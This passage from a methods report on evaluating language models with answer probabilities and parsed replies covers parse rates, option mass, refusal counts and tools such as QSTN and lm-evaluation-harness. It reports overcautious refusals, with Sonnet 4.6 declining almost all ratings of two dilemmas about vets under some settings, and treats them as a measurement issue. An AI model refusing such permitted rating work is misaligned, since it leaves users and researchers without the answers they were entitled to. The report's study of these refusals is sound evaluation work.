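| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 6,912 | 81% | 736 of 1,728 (43%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high reasoning | 6,048 | 87% | 891 of 1,296 (69%) |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 6,048 | 100% | 1,296 of 1,296 (100%) |

Even with a readable rate of 81%, Sonnet 4.5 kept fewer than half of its planned blocks. It also had the largest apparent yes-no bias in the study, -0.91 on a scale from -1 to 1. Huang marks this configuration and eight others with a dagger in the main results, so readers see the warning beside each estimate.

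The tables also helped explain why the original rule could not parse 2,400 of Sonnet 4.6's replies. All but one contained an answer, but the model had put emphasis marks around the word and its full stop. The share of replies that could be parsed ranged from 44% to 78% across the four versions of the question, and it correlated at 0.50 with the strength of the model's moral stance. Analysing only those replies would therefore have over-represented dilemmas on which the model had a firm view. Huang reports the results under both the original rule and a more permissive one, and the conclusions about the direction of the effects hold under both.

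Some models refused to rate two dilemmas about vets. Huang reported these dilemmas separately and left them out of the main comparison for every model, so all models were compared on the same dilemmas. Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of 480 ratings of the two dilemmas under two settings, but none with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact settings.

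Publishing the requested reasoning setting may not be enough. With reasoning effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls. An evaluation should publish how many reasoning tokens the model actually used, along with the model version and the dates of the requests.

As with surveys, a low refusal rate did not guarantee a sound measurement. The largest biases occurred in configurations that refused less than 1% of the time.

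An answer-token evaluation can't copy these tables directly, because its software always returns a number. The readable rate would be 100% for every model, even one that would never have written a letter. The evaluation has to report option mass instead of the readable rate.

### What current tools record

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package for giving questionnaires to language models. The package can reverse the order of the options, remove "don't know", add or remove a middle category, and insert typing errors or paraphrases. An evaluator can therefore automate much of the sensitivity analysis.

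QSTN's *Parser* describes a function that adds up the probabilities of the spellings an evaluator lists for each answer, such as "Y", "Yes" and "Yeah", and then rescales the totals to add up to 1. The rescaling removes the option mass, which is the total probability on the listed answers. The function also covers only the tokens that the interface returned, so an answer missing from those tokens gets no probability. Without a list of spellings, the function returns every token it received. The evaluator should save the original log probabilities before using either output.

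QSTN can also have a second model classify written replies. It offers a label for replies without a valid answer, but the label is off by default. Unless the evaluator turns it on, the second model can choose only from the survey's own options and may record a refusal as one of them. For replies in JSON, a structured data format, QSTN stores the log probabilities beside the answer. It flags each reply it cannot parse and keeps the text, so an evaluator can count every reply.

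Guo and colleagues note that the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, has a setting for an answer stem. The program scores multiple-choice tasks from the log-likelihood of each option. An evaluator who saves these values can convert them to probabilities and sum these to get the option mass, if each option is a single token or its probability includes an end-of-answer factor. The saved values do not show which other tokens were probable, so the second and third checks need a separate run.

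Evaluators may also be using the method without having chosen it. Guo and colleagues found that AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to instructions, reads log probabilities over a fixed option set in 12 of its 44 configurations for judging models. In OpenCompass, another evaluation package, 27 of 131 configurations that use a model as the grader quote a lettered question and then read the grader's first "A" or "B". A grader set up this way may answer the quoted question instead of grading the response to it.

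### How strong is the support for each recommendation?

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Inspect the most probable token and the end of the prompt | Experiments, mostly on open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters |
| Rotate the options | Experiments on 43 models |
| Compare the letters with written replies | Experiments by several research groups |
| Publish refusal rates for each group | Algebra, and an experiment in which one of three models refused |
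| Publish option mass and worst-case bounds | Algebra |
| Add up spelling variants before dividing | Algebra |
| Fix thresholds before seeing scores | Survey practice |
| Account for all the probability in separate classes | Survey practice |
| Audit a random sample from each topic and condition | Survey practice |

The recommendations based on algebra are the most secure, because they hold for any model whose option tokens represent the options. The experiments show that the failures happen, but not how often they happen in the strongest current models. The recommendations from survey research rely on an analogy between people and models, but the case for fixing thresholds in advance applies equally to both.

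### Cost and a minimum version

Scoring a model on 1,000 two-option items in both orders takes 2,000 forward passes. The audit takes more computation. With 100 items in both orders, five first tokens per prompt and 20 continuations of each token, it produces 20,000 replies. At 150 tokens each, that is 3 million tokens, or 50 minutes of computing at 1,000 tokens per second. Another model can classify the replies, and a person who checks 200 of its decisions at 15 seconds each needs another 50 minutes. The scoring and the audit have to be repeated for every model and for every experimental condition that changes the prompt.

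An evaluator without the resources for this can still save the unnormalised option probabilities and the list of most probable tokens for each item, and publish them with the option mass and worst-case bounds. The evaluator can also look at the most probable token on every item, and can sample one free response to each of 50 random items per condition, read the responses, and count the refusals. If the true refusal rate is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish Alder's 30% from Birch's 4%, but not 30% from 25%.

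If a hosted model returns no token probabilities, the evaluator can sample written replies and publish counts like Huang's.
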